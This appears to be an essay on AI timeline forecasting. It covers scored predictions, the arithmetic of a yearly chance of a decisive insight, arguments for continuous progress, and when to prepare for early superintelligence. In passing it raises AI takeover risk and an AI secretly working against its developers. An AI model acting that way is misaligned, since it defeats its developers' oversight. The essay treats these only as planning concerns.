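The accuracy of forecasts is easier to check when the questions are set in advance and every answer is scored, as in the contest on four AI tests that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. One of the tests, MATH, uses problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. At the end of that month, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. AI also beat the forecast on a broad test of knowledge, but progress in recognising deliberately altered images was slower than predicted.

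In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano made forecasts that allowed a cleaner comparison between their views of AI. They gave odds on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, at the last contest in that period, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Neither company had released its system before the contest, so outsiders had to rely on the companies to confirm that the systems were built in time.

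Yudkowsky did slightly better. If we take their odds of gold as 16% and 8%, the result was twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Neither had committed to a probability of gold above 50%.

Christiano had also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem below 4%, and no AI did. Under the rules agreed for the forecast, the hardest was usually problem 6, which both systems failed to solve in 2025. DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, but they took far longer than the contest allows. The hardest problem under the rules that year was also problem 3 rather than problem 6, because of the two problems' subjects, and DeepMind's systems didn't solve problem 3.

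In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task was about 2061 in 2016 and about 2060 in mid-2022. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047. Nobody can yet say which of these dates is closest, but researchers had clearly not expected what they saw between the last two surveys.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months and found that most groups had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The table includes his own forecasts.

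| Forecast by | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
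| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The result came about 28 years earlier than the last forecast predicted, and less than two years after the researchers made that forecast. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

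Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small gain. On many tests, doubling a very low score takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can be improving rapidly even when its scores are low.

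Some forecasts were about right or too optimistic. 80,000 Hours describes a group who expected AGI early. On average, their predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' yearly revenue, which reached $30 billion instead of the $16 billion they expected. Todd found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy.

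### When AI came later than predicted

Over a longer period, the most famous errors are in the other direction, with forecasters expecting progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Old and recent forecasts showed the same pattern, which suggests that many people were choosing a date that felt comfortably far away rather than basing it on a trend.

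Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis by 2020. Neither happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but expanding it to other cities took years. A car that handles ordinary traffic well can still be unfit for use because it mishandles rare events, and fixing those errors takes much longer than people expect after an early demonstration.

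The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses and one success among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026. All four misses were too early:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the website deliberately features the most prominent ones, which tend to be bold.

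Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, while prominent forecasts about jobs and products have mostly predicted change too soon. Superintelligence is an ability, so the errors on test scores may be the better guide. But superintelligence requires more than doing well on tests with known answers, and Simon's forecasts, which were also about abilities, were too early.

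### Wright, Rutherford and Szilard

People who want preparation to start early often tell a story about Wilbur Wright. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. In another version, based on Orville's memory, he said a thousand years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Both accounts date from after their success, so the exact number is uncertain, but his discouragement was real. Their 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables of air pressure led them to expect. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and made better tables. Wilbur made his forecast when the work was going badly, and within months he had test results that changed his mind.

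On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. While crossing a street, he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story comes from Szilard's own recollections, which aren't reliable enough to confirm the common claim that he had the idea within a day of the speech. He applied for a patent the following March.

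The usual story is a little unfair to Rutherford. He was talking about firing particles at atoms with the methods of the day, and he was right that those used far more energy than they released. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic energy more seriously in private and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. Szilard didn't have a way to release the energy either, because he didn't know which element would work. Fission was discovered five years later, and Fermi's pile came four years after that.

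Even so, both stories show that a leading expert may give no warning shortly before a breakthrough. Wright knew as much about flight as almost anyone alive, and Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus. We shouldn't count on AI researchers to warn us if the missing idea for superintelligence is a year away.

These stories don't show how often this happens, because people remember them for being surprising. Suppose 1,000 experts each say that some invention is at least 50 years away, and 980 are right. A book of striking examples would include only the 20 who were wrong. Nuclear physics also has an example of an expert being too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. A writer could cite either Rutherford or Bhabha, depending on which conclusion they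 wanted to support.

Contests and surveys are better evidence because their organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. But even a long list of scored forecasts can provide less evidence than it seems to. Most of the recent forecasts in Todd's review were too low for the same reason. AI had begun to improve faster, and forecasters weren't sure that would last. Their errors are therefore closer to one large error than to a dozen small ones. A forecaster who now corrects for this by expecting everything sooner will do well if progress keeps speeding up, but will predict too much progress if it slows down.

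## How far should the chance of a jump move the expected date?

If a forecast leaves out the chance of a sudden insight, we can add it with a short calculation. Take a forecast that gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 25% within four and 50% within eight, assuming no jump. Now suppose that each year there is also a 3% chance that someone finds a decisive insight, one that brings superintelligence at once. Statisticians call a yearly chance like this a hazard rate. For the first two years, the calculation goes like this:

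1. The chance that ordinary progress doesn't produce superintelligence is 90%.
2. The chance that nobody finds the insight in either year is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%.
3. If the two are independent, the chance that both routes fail is 0.90 × 0.94, or about 85%. That leaves a 15% chance of superintelligence.

In general, if h is the hazard rate:

new chance within t years = 1 − (1 − old chance) × (1 − h)ᵗ

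| Yearly chance of a decisive insight | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 50% | 8 years |
| 0.5% | 11% | 26% | 52% | 7.6 years |
| 3% | 15% | 34% | 61% | 6.2 years |
| 10% | 27% | 51% | 78% | 3.9 years |

The possibility of a sudden insight adds the most percentage points to the later figures. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, it adds 11 points to the chance of arrival within eight years and only 5 to the chance within two years. The proportional increase is larger for the two-year chance, which grows by half, while the eight-year chance grows by only about a fifth. At 0.5% a year, the possibility of an insight hardly changes any of these figures.

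### Has the forecast already counted the insight?

Many forecasters already allow for breakthroughs. Suppose the forecast of 10%, 25% and 50% includes a 3% yearly chance of a decisive insight. Ordinary progress alone then accounts for only 4%, 15% and 36%. Anyone who adds another 3% to the forecast is in effect assuming a yearly chance of about 6%.

Forecasts that extend a trend already include some new ideas. Reasoning models are one reason Epoch's index has risen so fast since 2024, so extending that line assumes that people will keep making discoveries of about that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. Even in the scenario where rapid progress continues, developers find new algorithms. In another, progress stalls, and one possible reason is a lack of major breakthroughs. The extra hazard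 rate should therefore cover only insights much bigger than the ones behind the trend.

One way to check whether a forecast includes the chance of a jump from a single insight is to ask the forecasters what date they would predict if they knew that no such insight was coming. If the date stays the same, they probably left that chance out.

### A shortcut or a missing requirement

In the calculation, the insight is a shortcut, so it can only bring the date forward. But superintelligence may require the insight. If the insight has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait for it would be 23 years.

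Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of superintelligence is then 11% within two years, 23% within four and 41% within eight. Compared with the original forecast, arrival within two years is slightly more likely, but the median wait rises from eight years to between ten and eleven. If the yearly chance from ordinary progress stays the same after year eight as it was in years four to eight, the chance of still having no superintelligence after 20 years rises from 15% to 31%. Someone who believes AI lacks a crucial idea may therefore have good reason to expect superintelligence later than most people do, while still taking seriously the chance that it arrives within two years.

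### Other assumptions

The insight may also take time to use. If superintelligence comes two years after the insight, and nobody has found the insight yet, the two-year figure goes back to 10%, and the other two become 29% and 58%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives reasons to expect a delay. Small experiments can miss an idea that helps only large systems, and developers have to make a new method work well on existing chips and software. The report warns that if AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough, putting it into practice could take many years.

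Most insights won't be decisive. This forecast's median is eight years away, so a decisive insight has to be worth roughly eight years of progress. The first reasoning models were worth less than one year. An insight might also greatly improve one ability but leave others too weak for superintelligence. The hazard rate is therefore the chance that someone finds a major insight, multiplied by the chance that the insight is enough to produce superintelligence.

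The two routes may not be independent either. If generous funding speeds up both ordinary progress and the search for insights, they will often succeed in the same futures, and the insight will add less than the table suggests. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* prompted a similar dispute because it multiplies the chances of a series of conditions that must all hold. One reader objected that the conditions tend to hold together, so the true chance is higher than the product. The reply was that the paper had allowed for this. Here, correlation lowers the overall chance instead, because only one of the two routes has to succeed.

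### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

The most detailed case for a low hazard rate is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing, data and research effort. The paper's safety plan depends on this assumption because it involves testing each precaution on present systems and preparing for the next few steps up in scale. Shah and colleagues say they would very probably have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete.

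They can tolerate some jumps, as long as no jump takes a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success, jumps are rare enough to deal with one at a time, and each affects only a narrow ability. If a model suddenly becomes excellent at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably still stop it from carrying out a complicated and dangerous plan.

Their first argument is that thousands of researchers are working on many parts of the problem. Suppose overall progress is the average of 25 lines of research. If one line makes five years' progress in a year and the others each make one year's, the average is 1.16 years, so the breakthrough adds only 0.16 years. If progress instead depends on the weakest part, a breakthrough anywhere else achieves little. Researchers also tend to find the easiest big improvements first. These points are weaker if one part is holding back all the others,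 as it would be with Bostrom's last key insight.

The second argument is that researchers can often predict general ability from smaller models. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing. In another, predictions for models with ten times as much computing were off by up to 20 points. Large jumps on single tasks do happen, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. In the two examples they give, the new model was trained with about ten times as much computing as the previous one.

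Shah and colleagues find the most compelling argument for a jump to be that AI may cross a threshold. For example, many new abilities might appear together once a system can reason coherently for long enough. Such thresholds do exist, since asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. But average scores with this method still improve smoothly as models grow, and other technologies have thresholds without jumping often. They therefore expect thresholds to have little effect.

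Shah and colleagues know of no theory that rules out jumps, and they accept that a new training method could bring one, though they think it unlikely. They also say that the historical comparison may not apply to a big enough change of paradigm, after which they would have to rethink their whole approach. That exception covers most of what Byrnes predicts. Experiments with larger versions of the same kind of model are good evidence against surprises from scale, but they can't show what would happen if someone found a different way of learning. Shah and colleagues answer this only by saying that jumps are generally rare and that today's methods have no promising rival, and they call the second point "not decisive".

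Superintelligence could also come early even if progress is continuous. Shah and colleagues think it could follow quickly if AI takes over AI research, because research effort would suddenly grow. Progress would then be very abrupt in calendar time, even though it stayed smooth relative to the effort put in.

### Rare but possible

The 2025 safety report similarly calls sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms "rare" but says they can't be ruled out, and it describes the evidence as very limited. Some of that evidence comes from statistical models of past records. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) modelled how people improve their record times for finishing video games, then applied the method to AI tests. It found that a more than tenfold improvement happens at most once in every fifty new records.

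A rate of one such leap in fifty records could mean a yearly chance as high as 10% on a test where people set five new records a year. But an insight that brought superintelligence would have to cause a leap across nearly all tests, not just one.

The 2026 edition gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, but it reports a pilot study in which experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Such progress would put AI four years ahead of schedule by the method used for measuring jumps, whether it came from one insight or many small improvements. Progress has sped up since the report, which said the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR now finds that it doubles every 3.6 months. That is nearly twice the old pace, while six years of progress in two would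 require three times the old pace.

### Is AI different from other technologies?

AI Impacts calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". It was not convinced by any argument that AI should be an exception, though it considers the question open. Several of those arguments look stronger now than when the group assessed them around 2018.

One reason a jump could happen is that AI's skills are uneven. A driverless car that is safe enough in every way may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first AI that can replace a person at everything will be far better than people at many things. AI is already much better at proving theorems than at work that needs judgement. If one insight supplied the missing judgement, the resulting AI might be well beyond human level from the start.

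AI Impacts replies that people already use machines for whatever machines do best, so replacing the person adds less than it seems to. It grants that speed can be an exception, because a fast computer that can't drive safely can't make a human driver any faster. AI research may be similar, since a system that needs a person's judgement at every step can go only as fast as the person.

Another argument is that AI can help improve itself. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world, but said quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Such models now exist, and METR has measured a speed-up at Anthropic that it attributes mostly to AI.

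The group also said it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress had included a substantial jump on a measure that people were trying hard to improve. The wave of solved mathematical problems in 2026 comes close to meeting that condition, although it was spread over several months and general ability improved much less. It is a reason to estimate the chance of a jump at somewhat above the historical base rate.

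### What yearly chance is reasonable?

We can't measure the hazard rate directly, but several rough methods give a range. A simple one is Laplace's rule, under which something that hasn't happened in n years has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening next year. People have worked on AI since 1956, so after 70 years without a decisive insight the rule gives 1 ÷ 72, or 1.4%. If we count only the 16 years since modern deep learning began, it gives 5.6%.

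Tom Davidson used a more careful version of this method in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate covers every route to AGI, not just a sudden insight. But it leaves out some of the best reasons to expect AGI soon, because the isolated person wouldn't know that AI now writes software and proves theorems.

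| Starting point | Yearly chance of a decisive insight |
|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more in other technologies | About 0.6% |
| A new paradigm, if one in five is enough for superintelligence | 1% to 2% |
| No decisive insight in 70 years of AI research | 1.4% |
| No decisive insight in 16 years of deep learning | 5.6% |

AI Impacts found an average chance of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps. It recorded about six times as many jumps of ten years or more, so the first row scales that average up, although AI Impacts measured many of those jumps against doubtful trends. The second row uses Alexander's estimates in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which come to roughly 6% to 9% a year for a new paradigm. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and doubling it would double the result.

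AI's own record can't narrow the range much. The transformer, the biggest measured jump from a single idea in the 16 years since deep learning began, was worth a little under two years of progress. If the yearly chance of a decisive insight were 10%, the chance of seeing none in those 16 years would have been only 19%. At 3%, it would have been 61%. The record therefore favours 3% over 10% by about three to one, but it barely distinguishes 3% from 0.5%.

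A hazard rate of 1% to 3% a year for such an insight seems reasonable for now. If the insight is a shortcut that works at once, and the forecast had left it out, this raises the two-year chance of superintelligence from 10% to between 12% and 15%, and the eight-year chance from 50% to between 54% and 61%. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely in the next few years would need a much higher rate to change their median date, but even 1% a year could make up most of their estimate for the first two years.

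### When AI does the research

These estimates assume that people keep looking for insights at about the present pace, but AI may speed up the search. Alexander's formula, counting from the transformer nine years ago, gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years. If research runs at twice the usual pace, six years' worth gets done in those three years, and the chance rises to 6 ÷ (9 + 6), or 40%. At ten times the usual pace, the chance is 77%.

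This probably overstates the effect. AI may help researchers improve existing methods much more than it helps them find new ones, and new ideas may become harder to find. A reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* usefully suggests starting from a rate of one major conceptual breakthrough every ten years, based on the research effort of the 2010s, and adjusting it for how many new kinds of experiment researchers can now run each month. Lines of code would be a poor measure, since a company could write ten times as much code without trying anything new.

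AI could also shorten the wait between an insight and superintelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. The feedback loop can still slow down, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles:

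length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take more than four years. If r is 1.4, each takes 18% less time, and ten doublings take less than five months. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit either a slowdown or an explosion.

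The model also leaves out the time needed to build and train each new system. Forethought has since argued that this time limits how explosive progress can be. If each round of improvement takes at least three months, there can be only four rounds in a year, however large each one is. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that AI-run research fits more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it fits in more than ten. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises against trusting the exact numbers.

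To combine both effects with the original forecast, suppose an insight has a 3% chance of arriving each year and normally takes two years to produce superintelligence. In the last row, AI takes over AI research two years from now, which triples the yearly chance to 9% and cuts the wait to six months.

| Assumption | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive insight | 10% | 25% | 50% |
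| 3% a year, with a two-year wait | 10% | 29% | 58% |
| The same, until AI takes over the research after two years | 10% | 39% | 72% |

The tripled chance and the six-month wait are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. AI-run research makes a jump matter much more, but only in the years after that research begins. The last row leaves out that AI-run research would also speed up ordinary progress. The AI Futures Project and some other forecasters already include that speedup, so anyone starting from their dates should add only the extra chance of a decisive insight.

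Experts disagree about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the changes after AGI will take months or decades.

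## Why prepare for an early arrival if a later one is more likely?

In the example forecast, allowing for a decisive insight raised the chance of superintelligence within two years to only 12% to 15%, so a later date is much more likely. Preparing for an early arrival can still make sense for the same reason that people fit smoke alarms even though most houses never burn down. An alarm costs little compared with the damage a fire can do.

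### The cost of being too late

Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if superintelligence arrived early. If it arrives late, the money is wasted. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of an early arrival is above 1 in 20, or 5%. In general:

break-even chance = cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

Only the harm that the precaution would prevent counts here, so a terrible outcome doesn't justify a precaution that would do little about it. If the precaution has a one-in-ten chance of working, it prevents $2 billion of harm on average, and the break-even chance rises to 50%.

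Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. A government that starts monitoring AI chips too soon can stop. But once a company has trained a dangerous model, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone, because even the largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary disk drive. Barnett thinks we may not recognise the point of no return until we have passed it, and recommends acting while the necessary measures are still fairly cheap. This is a good argument for keeping options open, but a weaker one for a long ban on AI research, which would also delay any benefits of that research.

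The case is strongest for precautions that take almost no effort, such as writing a plan. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that if a scenario has more than a 10% chance of happening, somebody should have a plan for it. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would take his advice if it caused no more than three months' delay. At a minimum, he would want the company to protect its models and research secrets from theft, and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against its developers. He worried that nobody had published a detailed enough plan. The AI Futures Project has since published "Plan A", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a road map rather than another prediction.

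### Work that takes years

Work on a safeguard that takes three years to build has to start at least three years before superintelligence arrives. If officials wait until they are certain that arrival is three years away, they will finish just in time only if nothing goes wrong. They will probably never be certain. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when there will be time for only the crudest responses.

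We can roughly estimate how much waiting reduces the chance of being prepared. The example forecast gave superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance within eight. Under that forecast, a four-year project that starts now has a 75% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives. If it starts two years from now, the chance falls to about 63%.

Extra people can't always make up for a late start. In a 2014 essay, Ord suggested that some research has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. He was less sure of this than of his other reasons for starting early. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of at most about two years.

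A long lead time can also make a project less valuable, because a five-year project achieves nothing if superintelligence arrives in three years. Ord used to think this ruled out writing another book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But he thinks there is only about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world that soon, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best project is slow, the chance of an early arrival is usually a reason to start it soon, and only sometimes a reason to choose a faster one.

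### Fewer people will have worked on it

If superintelligence arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe than if it arrives late, so each person's work will be a larger share of the total. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Suppose people will have done 100 person-years of work by an early arrival and 1,000 by a late one. One more person-year is a 1% increase in the early case and a 0.1% increase in the late one, so it adds about ten times as much to the chance of success if arrival is early.

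To compare work aimed at an early arrival with work aimed at a late one, he multiplied three ratios:

1. The chance of an early arrival divided by the chance of a late one.
2. How relevant today's work would be to an early arrival, divided by how relevant it would be to a late one.
3. The total work people will have done by a late arrival, divided by the total by an early one.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so by their estimates, work focused on an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work focused on a late one, even though they thought a late arrival was more than four times as likely.

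The guesses varied so widely that their product ranges from 0.12, using the lowest ones, to 153, using the highest. They also date from 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI safety and "early" meant before about 2035.

This calculation assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so making a field 1% larger now keeps it 1% larger from then on. Under that assumption, late-focused work was about one and a half times as valuable as early-focused work. He thought the truth was somewhere in between, and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early arrivals.

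### The one-in-six example

Suppose a unit of effort aimed at an early arrival cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if arrival is early, and the same effort aimed at a late arrival cuts it by 0.1 points if arrival is late. In either case, the effort does nothing if arrival comes at the other time.

If an early arrival has a 25% chance, early-focused work cuts the risk by 0.125 points on average (0.25 × 0.5), and late-focused work cuts it by 0.075 points (0.75 × 0.1). If the chance is only 10%, the figures are 0.05 and 0.09, so late-focused work is better. The two are equal when the chance of an early arrival is one in six:

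break-even chance = late effect ÷ (early effect + late effect) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6

Early-focused work can therefore be the better choice even when a late arrival is nearly five times as likely. But this depends on how effective work done at short notice is. It would have to be very effective, and a hurried project has little time to train staff or repeat a failed experiment. The table shows what happens if early-focused work achieves less, while late-focused work still cuts the risk by 0.1 points.

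| Cut in risk from early-focused work if arrival is early | Early-focused work wins if the chance of an early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17% |
| 0.2 points | 33% |
| 0.1 points | 50% |
| 0.05 points | 67% |

Someone who thinks an early arrival has a 25% chance should choose early-focused work in the first row and late-focused work in all the others.

In practice, a lot of work helps no matter when superintelligence arrives. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if arrival is late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if arrival is early. If early-focused work cuts the risk by 0.5 points when arrival is early and by 0.04 points when it is late, the break-even chance of early arrival falls from 17% to about 11%. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving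 within two years should narrowly prefer late-focused work. If the possibility of a sudden insight raises that chance to 12%, early-focused work is better. Such a small change in the forecast can reverse the choice only when the two options are already close.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a reason to put less weight on preparing for an early arrival. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, and the two people who made the paper's estimates thought that future would be about 30% to 50% more valuable if AI took over AI research in 2035 rather than 2027. They thought a tiny group would be more likely to seize power in the 2027 case, because progress would probably be faster and institutions less prepared. Weighting the original example by their figures raises the break-even chance from 17% to between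 21% and 23%. They warn that they might easily have ranked the two dates the other way on another day, so the adjustment is more a reason to doubt the 17% figure than a correction to it.

### Who should prepare for what?

The best date to plan for also depends on what a person or organisation has to offer. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once will probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover if they assume an early arrival. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two and new organisations need time to hire and train people.

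*Timelines to what?* considers someone choosing between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. It uses Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, then gives extra weight to the early years, when fewer people will be working on the problem.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
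|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weights, the job covers 60% of the important decisions. The degree misses the first 15% but makes the person 1.4 times as effective for the next 45%, which is equivalent to covering 63%, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, the job scores 87 and the degree 60. The job's advantage therefore depends entirely on the weights, which by the post's own account are a crude adaptation of a survey that asked a slightly different question.

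In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests, as a rule of thumb, planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. In the example forecast, that date is a little under five years away, while the median is eight years away. One of Delaney's reasons is that people who prepare for an early arrival still have time to change their plans if it comes later, while people who prepare for a late arrival may not have time if it comes early.

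Delaney also shows how the choice can depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, so two people who agree on when superintelligence is likely to arrive can reasonably prepare for different dates. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may be in the early cases, when people are least prepared. If catastrophe is very likely, the early cases may be hopeless, and effort may do more good in the late cases, where there is some chance of success.

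### False alarms

If the chance of an early arrival is 10%, anyone who warns of one will look wrong nine times out of ten. Cotton-Barratt worried that if people took work on an early arrival as a prediction, and it didn't come, they would be less willing to listen later, when the danger was more likely. He also thought too many people already avoided this work for fear of looking silly.

Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, critics will use the date in the title of *AI 2027* to dismiss its authors. He observes that once someone names a year, most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining.

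The obvious reply is to give probabilities instead of dates. This helps with careful readers, but many people missed that the median forecasts behind *AI 2027* were later than 2027. The objection is therefore serious for public campaigns built around a year. It is much weaker against quiet measures, such as better protection for a company's models, which nobody will resent if superintelligence takes another 20 years.

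### Money and people can grow

Unlike emergency work, patient preparation gives money, skills and organisations time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, funds much of this work. Forethought says the movement has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large in nine years.

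For example, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by donating alone.

Growth in funding can also stop suddenly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, estimated that effective altruism's funding grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the organisations with a crucial role. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation went bankrupt, and the foundation collapsed with it.

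Recruiting and training people is also urgent even for someone who expects a late arrival, because a movement that starts sooner has longer to grow. In his 2014 essay, Ord guessed that an hour spent early on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later, while an hour of specific research done early might achieve less than a tenth of what it would nearer the time. But he was thinking of a risk that was mostly decades away. If superintelligence might arrive within four years, there is much less time to recruit the people who would do the later work.

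### Small chances of enormous harm

An argument that rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of enormous harm doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because it can justify opposite precautions. Someone could argue for banning AI because there is a tiny chance it will destroy humanity, or for rushing to build it because there is a tiny chance that only AI can save humanity.

Thorstad (2022) raises a related problem in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. People who want to make reducing threats to humanity's survival an overwhelming priority often say that the threats are very likely, but a high estimate of the danger tends to weaken their case. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century and survives this one, it can expect about four more. If the chance is 1%, it can expect about 99 more. Surviving this century is worth far less in the more dangerous world, because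 something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. People who give high estimates can avoid this problem by arguing that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be much safer once it has passed.

A 10% chance of superintelligence within two years is higher than many of the risks people insure against, and a precaution can be worth taking even if we count only the people alive today. The case for early preparation therefore doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or an enormous future. We can also require evidence that a precaution would work. A smoke alarm meets that requirement, but a ruinously expensive measure with no known effect doesn't, however bad the fire might be. Someone who thinks the chance of an early arrival is one in a million, though, has good reason to ignore it.

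### Would today's safety work still apply?

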